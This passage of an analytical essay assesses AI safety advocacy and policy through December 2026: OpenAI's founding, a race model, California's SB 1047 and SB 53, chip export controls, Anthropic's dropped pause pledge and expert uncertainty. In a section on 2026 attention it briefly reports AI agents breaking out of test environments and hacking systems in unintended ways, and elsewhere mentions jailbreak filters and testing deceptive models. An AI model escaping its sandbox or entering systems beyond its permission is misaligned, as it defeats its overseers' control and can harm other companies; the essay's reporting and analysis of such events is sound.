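One of the essay's cost figures can be checked for plausibility. In its scenario, models the size of GPT-4 cost several million dollars to build by 2026, compared with $100 million or more in reality. If that means a fall from $100 million in 2022 to $5 million in 2026, costs would have had to halve about every 11 months. Cheaper chips alone would be unlikely to achieve that, so better algorithms would have to supply much of the saving, even with fewer people working on them. The essay assumes that chips were still plentiful because other uses paid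 for them and Europe's monopoly maker of advanced chip equipment licensed its technology to chip companies such as Intel, Nvidia and TSMC. Without such luck, AI progress would also have been slower after its later start.

The argument assumes that founders have a lasting influence on a technology, since otherwise safety norms would have turned out much the same without them. But if founders matter that much, the early advocates probably also had a large influence on the speed of AI. Someone who doubts that individuals changed the timing should also doubt that they changed the norms by much.

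The record on norms is mixed. OpenAI was founded out of concern for safety, and that concern survived alongside ordinary business strategy. In 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", an unusual statement for a technology executive. By October 2022 Altman was recommending that OpenAI release a model partly because this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

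### A model in which extra resources can raise or lower the risk

Whether an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous depends partly on incentives, which economists can study without imagining an alternative history. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models companies competing to reach AGI.

Each company in the model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, which is enormously valuable. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. A catastrophe hurts every company, including any that stayed out of the race.

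If the same total resources are split among more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed. In an invented example, two companies with 50 units each might spend 20 apiece on safety, while ten companies with 10 units each might spend 2 apiece. The industry's total safety spending would fall from 40 units to 20.

The model also has a critical number of companies, above which reaching AGI has negative expected value for a company, yet companies still race. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that staying out offers no protection if other companies will cause the catastrophe regardless, so a company may as well take part and hope to win.

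Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the side of the critical number.

| Change | When AGI arrives | Chance that AGI leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| More companies, same total resources | Sooner | Higher |
| More resources per company, few companies | Sooner | Lower |
| More resources per company, many companies | Sooner | Higher |

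Extra money lets a company be both faster and safer when it has few competitors, but makes the race more dangerous when it has many. A donation to a safety-minded laboratory could therefore have helped or done harm depending on how many competitors it had, even if its staff were equally conscientious in both cases.

Applied to 2015, the model gives critics of OpenAI's founding a reason for concern, because OpenAI was an additional competitor. It also gives the founders a partial defence. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company which credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too, and that a cautious public project could make the race safer. OpenAI's promise to merge with a like-minded rival was an attempt at a credible commitment to caution.

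By Altman's account, though, DeepMind reacted to OpenAI by trying to hire its staff away, and Musk then told OpenAI to pay whatever it took. That doesn't look like a race slowing down, although a fight over recruits is weak evidence about how much either laboratory spent on safety.

The model doesn't show whether OpenAI's founding raised the risk overall. Its first result holds total resources fixed, but OpenAI brought new money into the industry. In the model, safety comes only from the companies' own spending, which leaves out what universities or governments might do with extra years. The critical number also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the winner would gain, which people in the industry still dispute. Google's internal budgets and release plans from 2014 to 2020 would help more than another theory. They could show whether Google spent more, hurried its releases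 or cut back on safety work because OpenAI existed.

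## AI policies whose verdict changed with time

Evidence on recent AI policies has become public much faster than the OpenAI founders' emails did, and opinion on some of these policies has already reversed more than once.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable if their models caused it. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but opposition then grew quickly. Winshell reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered against the bill by the time Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

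In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work on further legislation.

People judged the veto very differently at the time. Wiener called it a setback, but claimed in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the debate had greatly advanced AI safety internationally. As the bill's author, he could be expected to say that. In *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one person feared there would be no second attempt, because bills that keep coming back usually have a powerful special interest behind them, and expected no other state to copy a failed bill. Bailey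 (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, thought the veto could lead to more pragmatic policies.

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, also wrongly predicted that lawmakers in 2025 would focus on broad consumer-protection bills like the one Colorado had passed. Those bills made little progress, and Colorado delayed its own law.

The working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 included Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill. Its report mostly repeated the policies he had vetoed but did not seriously discuss liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom's office described it similarly in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing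 California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) advised California to keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, and a year later the working group's leaders used the same phrase to praise SB 53. One of those leaders, Tino Cuéllar, was also Carnegie's president, so the repeated phrase is evidence of how the idea spread rather than evidence that two groups reached it independently.

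The law that came out of this process was much weaker. The Assembly committee's analysis lists what SB 53 lost on the way, including:

- independent audits, which an earlier version required from 2030;
- nine tenths of the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- whistleblower protection for contractors;
- publication of risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, which now go to the state in confidence.

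These documents connect SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, to SB 53, which he signed, but they can't show that California would have had no such law without SB 1047. AI models kept improving, and Newsom's office also cited the lack of federal legislation. If Wiener had proposed a simple transparency law in 2024, Newsom might have signed it a year before SB 53. But the fight over SB 1047 may have made the weaker SB 53 look moderate. Anthropic supported SB 53, and industry opposition was quieter than it had been to SB 1047.

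The LessWrong prediction that nobody would copy SB 1047 has held up worst. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts all introduced similar measures in 2025, as Lawfare noted while arguing that Congress should override them. The prediction made an exception for copies promoted by the organisations behind SB 1047, so it was not entirely wrong if those organisations did most of the promoting.

### Did the bill provoke its opponents?

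Pluribus News wrote that the fight over SB 1047 "activated the venture capital industry", including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener told Fortune in July 2024 that he hadn't appreciated how toxic the division was. Opponents adapted, as Teles and Schmitt would have expected, by turning to Congress. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* announced a draft federal bill to stop any state from passing a similar law.

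In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Overriding state law in this way is called pre-emption. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls SB 1047 "likely a major inspiration" for the ban, though this is the author's inference. The article traces the idea to a policy analyst's blog post of May 2024, three months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The timing is consistent with that inference, but the ban would also have affected more than 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to rent-setting software, so the industry had other reasons to want it.

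TechNet, a trade group, provided better evidence when it asked for a moratorium on state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models". That description fits SB 1047 closely but hardly fits Colorado's law at all.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general had warned that the ban would cancel protections against AI-made explicit images and scam calls, and some Republicans objected on states' rights grounds, so the vote doesn't show near-unanimous support for laws like SB 1047. An unnamed political consultant told Obsolete that the industry's overreach had made it awkward for national Democrats to oppose state bills, as Nancy Pelosi had opposed SB 1047. If that is right, the backlash against SB 1047 helped later state bills.

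A second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a third. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), their draft would stop states for three years from making new laws about how companies build AI models, and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

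But the draft also copied much of SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and used much the same definition of catastrophic risk. It also included independent audits, which California had dropped, and required them every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The audits and transparency duties would expire after three years, along with the freeze on state laws.

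This makes "preparation" and "provocation" hard to separate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely overrides state rules without replacing them with a federal one, and that federal regulation is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single national one. If that is right, state bills lead to federal law partly because they alarm the industry.

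Whether the fight over SB 1047 was good for safety depends on which federal law results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raised the chance of a strong federal law by 10 percentage points and the chance that Congress overrides the states with almost nothing in return by 5 points. The fight then helped on balance if such an override does less than twice as much harm as a strong law does good.

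### The November 2026 elections

By 2026 both sides of the debate over AI regulation were spending heavily on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

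The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the author of New York's frontier AI law, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. At that point, a politician thinking of sponsoring a similar law had good reason to hesitate.

Five months later, the industry's victory looked much less impressive. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the Bores race mobilised AI safety advocates and that OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's donations. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million. In November, Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's law. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores, by then a former legislator, said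 that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite" for a campaign.

The groups' success rates are weak evidence of which had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%), compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%), with two races still uncalled. If 36 of Leading the Future's candidates would have won without its support, only 5 of its other 12 won, or 42%.

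The election also didn't show whether voters supported SB 1047. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, so many of these candidates would have won without help from either group. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but the campaign was largely about data centres, and someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on catastrophic risk.

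| Date | What people could see | What SB 1047 looked like |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A veto after fierce industry opposition | A failure |
| June 2025 | A report repeating many of its policies, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws before the Senate | Preparation and provocation at once |
| September 2025 | SB 53 signed, the ten-year ban defeated | Preparation |
| June 2026 | A new pre-emption draft, and Bores's defeat | Provocation |
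| November 2026 | Wiener elected, the industry's money unpopular | Preparation, for stricter federal rules too |

The last verdict could also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting another bill she shares with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

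At the end of 2026, the best-supported verdict on SB 1047 is that it prepared the way for SB 53, because documents link the bill to the working group and the working group to SB 53. SB 1047 probably also brought some opponents into politics earlier, though New York and Colorado were giving them other reasons to get involved. It is still unknown whether companies covered by SB 53 behave more safely because of it.

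### Did chip export controls slow China?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government's main stated concern was China's military. Some people in AI safety support the controls because they think a comfortable American lead might leave more time for caution.

In January 2025 the chip controls looked like a failure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones, and that summer Obsolete wrote that China's reported lag had shrunk from years to months. According to its technical report, DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the US government did not ban it until October 2023. The model therefore showed what a skilled team could do with chips that the first version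 of the controls allowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure of the export controls' effect. Chinese developers can learn from published American research, use chips they bought earlier or rent computing power abroad. A gap of a few months could mean that the controls did nothing, or that Chinese developers would have caught up without them.

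Figures on chips are more direct. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. That December the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is more than four times Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's 2025 output, which suggests that Chinese companies were still short of good chips. However, buyers may not purchase every chip they are licensed to buy, and the chips differ in quality.

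None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. What this shows about the export controls depends heavily on the cause. If American conditions held up the sales, the controls were still keeping chips out. If Beijing discouraged the purchases, as it had with a weaker Nvidia chip in 2025, China was limiting its own supply to help Huawei. That would be some evidence that the controls had strengthened China's push for domestic chips.

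However, the Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a large state fund for it in 2014. Many people saw Huawei's phone of August 2023, which had an advanced chip made in China, as a response to the controls, but much of the work behind it must have begun earlier. The controls also directly hinder Chinese chipmaking by denying it equipment. An evaluator would need to know how fast the industry would have grown with full access to foreign equipment and with customers free to buy from Nvidia.

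Even if both effects are real, the balance between them changes with time. Suppose China would have imported 1,000 units of advanced chips a year without controls and made 100 itself, with domestic output growing 20% a year. The controls cut imports to 200, but domestic output now grows 60% a year because buyers have nowhere else to go. After t years, China's yearly supply is

1,000 + 100 × 1.2^t without controls, and 200 + 100 × 1.6^t with them.

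After three years, the controls have nearly halved China's yearly chip supply, from about 1,170 units to 610. After five years, the supply is the same with or without the controls, and from then on China gets more new chips each year with them. If domestic output grew 40% a year under the controls, the crossover would take a little over seven years. These growth rates are invented, and China's total stock of chips would take longer to catch up than its yearly supply. Even so, evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same policy in 2025 and 2030.

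Smuggling and renting also complicate the count. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping get restricted chips to China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist and issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A scandal about Nvidia's links to Megaspeed also increased support in Congress for stricter controls, so the policy may tighten for reasons unrelated to evidence that it works.

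There is fairly good evidence that US export controls limited China's supply of advanced chips, and the shortage very probably slowed some Chinese AI work. The evidence that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking is weaker, because nobody has a credible estimate of how the industry would have grown without them. Their effect on AI risk is also uncertain, because American companies might use a longer lead to be more cautious or to build faster, and the controls may convince both governments that they are in an AGI race.

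### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Many people in AI safety considered the promise a success, since a leading company had agreed in advance to stop. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

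The exception covers the situation in which a pause would harm Anthropic most. An evaluator who checked in 2024 or 2025 would have found the promise in force, but that was little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep it under pressure. Competition is the obvious explanation for the change. Anthropic may also have concluded that if one company paused, a less careful one would take the lead. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI for a similar reason.

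Part of the win lasted. SB 53 now requires published safety plans, and Anthropic's policy was an early example of one. A company that materially changes its plan must publish a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't stop it from making the change. Dropping the pledge did not end all pauses either. In August 2026 Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic could now decide case by case whether to pause, whereas the old pledge was supposed to settle that in advance.

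### Why officials paid attention in 2026

In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

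Advocates had been asking for this kind of attention for years, but they may not have caused it. Other people had left AI companies with similar warnings, so comparing their departures with Coxon's resignation provides a rough test.

| Who resigned | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
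| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Sharma and Coxon had worked for the same company and gave similar warnings seven months apart, but Coxon's got roughly a hundred times as many views, according to figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The content of the warnings can't explain much of that difference.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that opposition to data centres had prepared the public to listen. In polls, this opposition became a majority in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. But the incidents with AI agents also happened between the two resignations, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the opposition to data centres. Senior colleagues also publicly backed Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and put the chance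 of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Chance may also have contributed. Lichtenberg describes "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible, and repeat it, because they keep hearing it. A post that happens to spread early can start a cascade when an equally good one does not. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

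The accord has clearer links to the incidents. It asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the signatories had disclosed such cases. But official concern had begun to grow earlier. In June, before the letter, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats that order as a response to the models' cybersecurity risks.

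Company interests help explain the form the accord took. It created no legal duties, and Trump said AI firms should police themselves. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors, although industry opposition had helped remove audits from SB 53 a year earlier. The accord's audits are easier for companies to accept because they choose the auditor and face no fine if they fail. A voluntary promise may also reduce the pressure for a law. The executives may still be sincere, since an agent that attacks another company is expensive and embarrassing for its developer whatever the law requires.

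Advocacy best explains why so many people were ready when the incidents came. Proposals for outside audits had circulated for years, and the companies employed people who already worried about catastrophe and could explain to the press what had gone wrong. Hubinger, for instance, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic. But if advocacy and the incidents reinforced each other, no single figure can measure advocacy's contribution. Suppose that 10 of 100 officials would treat AI catastrophe as a priority without advocacy or incidents, 15 with advocacy alone, 30 with incidents alone and 70 with both. Advocacy then adds 5 officials in a quiet year and 40 in a year of incidents. In this example, an evaluator who measured the effect in 2024, before the incidents, would have found only the smaller one.

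Company interests and advocacy also overlap. Anthropic paid for half of Public First Action's campaign for stricter rules, and some signatories of the employees' letter run the companies it concerned. An evaluator would learn more from the accord's drafts and notes of who proposed each clause than from the order in which events became public.

The attention has lasted into December. More than two dozen members of the House have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. On 3 December the White House met the accord's signatories and agreed with them that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

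Some of that attention may be making an AGI race more likely. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The officials who set it up had heard that summer's warnings. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the start of February 2027, should give a first indication of how it weighs safety against staying ahead.

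## Expert judgement and course correction before results are in

People in AI safety have to plan next year's work long before they have evidence of how last year's turned out, so they rely heavily on the judgement of experienced colleagues. Two of those colleagues have said publicly how little they know about whether their own work does more good than harm, and they drew opposite conclusions from that uncertainty.

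### Why Holden Karnofsky still recommends AI work

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, host Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined AI project might be 60% likely to help and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful, or whether the split was closer to 51/49. Karnofsky said he would probably accept 60/40 for someone with narrow aims. But most people enter the field hoping to improve humanity's long-run future, and for them he thought the odds were worse than 51/49, more like "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive number.

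Some people have since paraphrased this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse. He never gave that figure, and the second number in Wiblin's question included projects that make no difference. Wiblin thought almost all of the work would probably turn out not to matter.

Karnofsky's argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI work affects several dangers at once, and reducing one can increase another. Better control over AI systems makes it harder for AI to take over, but could help a small group of people seize power.
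2. Good work can have harmful side effects. A promising safety method might draw people away from a better one, or make companies confident enough to move faster.
3. Each time he reconsiders a project, he thinks of new reasons for and against it, so he expects a well-informed estimate to be close to 50%.
4. People can still tell good projects from bad ones slightly better than chance.
5. The stakes are so high that even a slight advantage is worth having.

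He concluded that AI is probably the most important problem to work on, though not by orders of magnitude, and that he has to accept that his own impact might be negative.

The last two steps depend on numbers nobody has. If a project does either S units of good, with probability p, or S units of harm, its expected value is (2p − 1)S. An AI project that is 51% likely to help therefore has an expected value of 2% of its stakes, compared with 80% for a project in another field that is 90% likely to help. The AI project is the better choice only if its stakes are more than 40 times as large. Its expected value becomes negative if harmful projects do 5% more damage on average than helpful ones do good.

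Wiblin objected that doubling all AI safety work would surely be better than a 51/49 bet. Karnofsky agreed, because errors average out across many people. But errors average out only if people make different ones. If 10,000 independent, equally large projects each have a 51% chance of helping, the chance that they help overall is about 98%. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two projects, that chance falls to about 58%. People in AI safety share funders, theories and friends, so one mistaken belief about how governments react to warnings could push many projects in the wrong direction.

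### Why Jesse Clifton stepped down

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), reported in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. In his announcement, Clifton (2025) wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce s-risks, meaning that we don't know whether it raises or lowers expected total suffering. He thought it plausible that the same applied to attempts to improve total welfare.

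Anthony DiGiovanni, one of three researchers at the center who came to a similar view, later set out the argument in detail. As DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presents it, the argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, you need a reason to expect that you would still prefer it if you could weigh all the consequences.
2. If you understand the consequences too vaguely, you have no such reason. Any exact estimate would be arbitrary, so you can't rank the actions.
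3. People's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that vague, partly because there are possibilities nobody has thought of.

Concern for everyone's welfare therefore gives no reason to choose one action over another. Other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, still apply.

This differs from thinking the chance of helping is exactly 50%. Suppose the evidence supports any figure from 40% to 60%. The expected value then runs from −0.2S to +0.2S, and a small extra benefit would shift that range only slightly. Karnofsky would accept a best guess just above the middle, but DiGiovanni thinks nothing justifies choosing that point over the others.

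The essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that a question can be very difficult without being impossible to judge. Its main example is that people can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad for the world, even though they can't foresee all the consequences. The essay also suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects.

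That suggestion is plausible for saving a life but helps less with advocacy, where the visible effects are mostly proxies and the surrogate paradox can arise. However, DiGiovanni's third premise is a very strong claim about every pair of actions. It is easier to accept that nobody knows whether a particular AI campaign is net positive than that nobody can rank any two actions at all.

Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the argument seriously but remained convinced that the center should continue, as did its board and other staff. They did not explain in their part of the announcement which premise they rejected. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) has since planned research on how to tell whether its own projects could make things worse.

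Clifton moved part of his time to grantmaking for animal welfare, though he thought his argument might also apply to that work. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) explores one possible response, which is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and act on the rest. This would remove most of the reason for AI advocacy, since its main intended benefit is among the consequences in dispute.

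### What the experts' testimony is worth

Experience improves judgement when people find out whether they were right, and Karnofsky and Clifton have had little chance to find out. For example, there is still no agreement on whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did more good than harm. To distinguish a 51% chance of helping from a 50% chance, an evaluator would need to know whether each of about 19,600 independent projects did more good than harm. Even distinguishing a 60% chance from a 50% chance would take about 200 projects.

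Their motives are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. Clifton gave up leading work that he had considered the most important in the world for six years. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder. His doubts about his own impact go against that interest, while his advice that many people should work at AI companies fits it.

Counting expert opinions would not help much either. Clifton and the three colleagues who agreed with him had worked together on the same questions, so their four judgements were not independent. Also, people who decide that their work may be harmful tend to leave, so a survey of the center's leaders would have shown more confidence after Clifton left than before, even if nobody had learned anything.

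The most useful part of such testimony is the list of ways work could do harm, because other people can check these, unlike the figure "50+ε%". For example, they can check whether a safety method is displacing a better one or whether a company is using it to justify an earlier release.

### Quick feedback on tasks and hidden failure

Karnofsky also argued that AI safety has changed from frustrating, mostly theoretical work into a field with many well-defined projects, and he listed 39 that he would like to see. Researchers can now find out quickly whether they have solved a problem they set themselves. For example, they can train a model to be deceptive and test whether their methods detect it, or build a filter against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and count how many still succeed.

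Other people in the field warn of "hidden failure", in which a project attracts users, citations and funding but has no effect on the risk, or increases it. They say this can happen because a team works on the wrong problem, chooses a solution that doesn't address the problem, or carries out a good solution badly. Tests on the task itself are good at catching bad execution and sometimes catch a bad solution, but they rarely show that the team chose the wrong problem.

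Both claims can be true of the same project. Suppose a new filter cuts successful attacks from 50 in every 1,000 attempts to 5, and the team learns this within days. The company then feels safe enough to release a more capable model, with which each successful attack does more than ten times as much harm. Total harm goes up for the same number of attempts, even though the filter works as the team reported.

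Karnofsky recognises this problem, which is why he can be enthusiastic about the projects and still so unsure whether their net effect is good or bad. Better feedback on tasks saves years of effort on filters that don't work, but it gives advocates and field-builders little help in judging whether their work contributes to an AGI race.

### Five ways to correct course sooner

Some methods could reveal harm earlier, and others limit how much harm people do before they learn of it.

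| Method | Effect on delay | Effect on confounding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written predictions with dates | Makes early signs count as evidence | Helps only if they predict a difference from a comparison group | Staff time, and material that opponents can quote |
| Stopping conditions set in advance | Shortens the time between a bad sign and a response | No better than the measure that triggers them | False alarms and lost momentum |
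| Slower growth until first results | Reduces how much people commit before they know more | None | Lost benefits if the work is good |
| Outside reviewers paid to look for harm | May find a harmful mechanism before its final effect | Can test explanations that staff overlook | Fees and access to private records |
| Preference for reversible steps | Limits lasting damage while people wait | None | Weaker measures |

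To see how they might work together, suppose a group wants to repeat ControlAI's approach in the Netherlands. The figures in this example are invented. The group has €1 million a year to brief the 150 members of the House of Representatives and ask them to sign a statement calling superintelligence a threat to national security. Critics fear that the briefings will make politicians want a Dutch AGI project.

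To settle this, supporters and critics need to predict something on which they disagree. The number of signatures won't do, because both may expect plenty. Supporters might instead predict that 10% of signatories will call for a national AGI project within a year, and critics that 30% will. If 8 of the first 30 signatories do so, that result is about 26 times as likely if the critics are right as if the supporters are. An observer who began with even odds should then be 96% confident in the critics' prediction. In the earlier example, a century without a catastrophe barely separated the two camps.

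The news could still explain the result, for instance if a powerful new Chinese model alarmed every politician that year. The group could draw lots to decide which 75 members to brief this year and which 75 to brief the next, and predict the difference between them. If 10% of the unbriefed members and 30% of the briefed ones called for an AGI project, the comparison would have about an 88% chance of detecting the difference. Spillovers from briefed to unbriefed members could still hide some of the harm.

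The group could also promise to stop new briefings if briefed members were at least 10 percentage points more likely than the others to want an AGI project. A gap that large would appear about 2% of the time if the briefings had no effect, and about 94% of the time if they raised support from 10% to 30%. Checking the figures every month would catch harm sooner but produce more false alarms.

A stopping condition is weak if the group can drop it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The funder could instead hold back the second year's money until someone outside the group has checked the figures. That delay would make it harder for the group to keep staff, and a campaign that stopped because of a false alarm might not regain its political contacts.

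### When slower growth is worth it

When effort grows quickly, most of it has no visible results yet. The Dutch group might therefore work in one country for two years before deciding whether to expand to five. Suppose each year of campaigning in a country does one unit of good if the approach helps and one unit of harm if it doesn't. The group has four years in total. After the first two, it expands if the verdict is favourable and stops otherwise.

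| Chance that the approach helps | Five countries at once | One first, verdict always right | One first, verdict right 75% of the time | One first, verdict no better than a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

The table gives the expected units of good. Someone as uncertain as Karnofsky should strongly prefer to start in one country if the first two years can show whether the work does good or harm. Someone who is 80% confident should start in all five. If the trial can't show this, starting slowly only means doing less, so a funder who asks for slower growth should also pay for a test.

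The post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* mentions a more extreme version, saving money until the evidence is good enough. This protects against funding something harmful, but the evidence may arrive after governments and companies have made the decisions that matter.

### Paying people to look for harm

The Dutch group could set aside €50,000, or 5% of its yearly budget, for reviewers whose only task is to find ways the campaign might be increasing the risk. They could interview politicians who refused to sign, officials who allocate money for AI, and industry lobbyists. Those people may tell an outsider things they would not tell a campaigner. The reviewers could also check whether arguments for a national AGI project use the campaign's briefing papers.

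Prizes are another way to pay for criticism. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, 2026) offered $7,000 for the best responses to DiGiovanni's work on cluelessness, plus up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. Critics of a philosophical argument need only the published text, but someone reviewing a campaign also needs emails, meeting notes and the cooperation of people with reasons to stay silent.

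Reviewers may exaggerate harm if they earn more for finding it, or play it down if they hope for another contract. The group could pay a fixed fee, let the funder choose the reviewers, and agree to publish their report whatever the findings. Reviewers from outside AI safety would have fewer friends to protect, but would need longer to understand the subject.

### Steps that people can take back

The group could begin with private briefings, since a national advertising campaign would be harder to undo once the public had seen it. It could also ask for an incident-reporting law with an expiry date before asking for a new government agency with its own computing power.

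Repealing a law doesn't reverse all of its effects. Karnofsky doubts that preserving options makes sense in policy at all, because advocates can't control who will be in power when a government uses an option they gave it. An agency created to monitor dangerous AI could later run a national AGI project. The useful test of a measure is therefore what the least trustworthy plausible government could do with it before anyone managed to repeal it.

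DiGiovanni says that even research and learning can backfire, for instance by drawing attention to an idea that turns out to be harmful. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* replies that such possibilities don't seem severe enough to undermine learning in general. The reply is convincing for practical purposes, because interviewing 20 legislators could go wrong but commits a country to much less than creating a new agency does.

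### When waiting for evidence does harm

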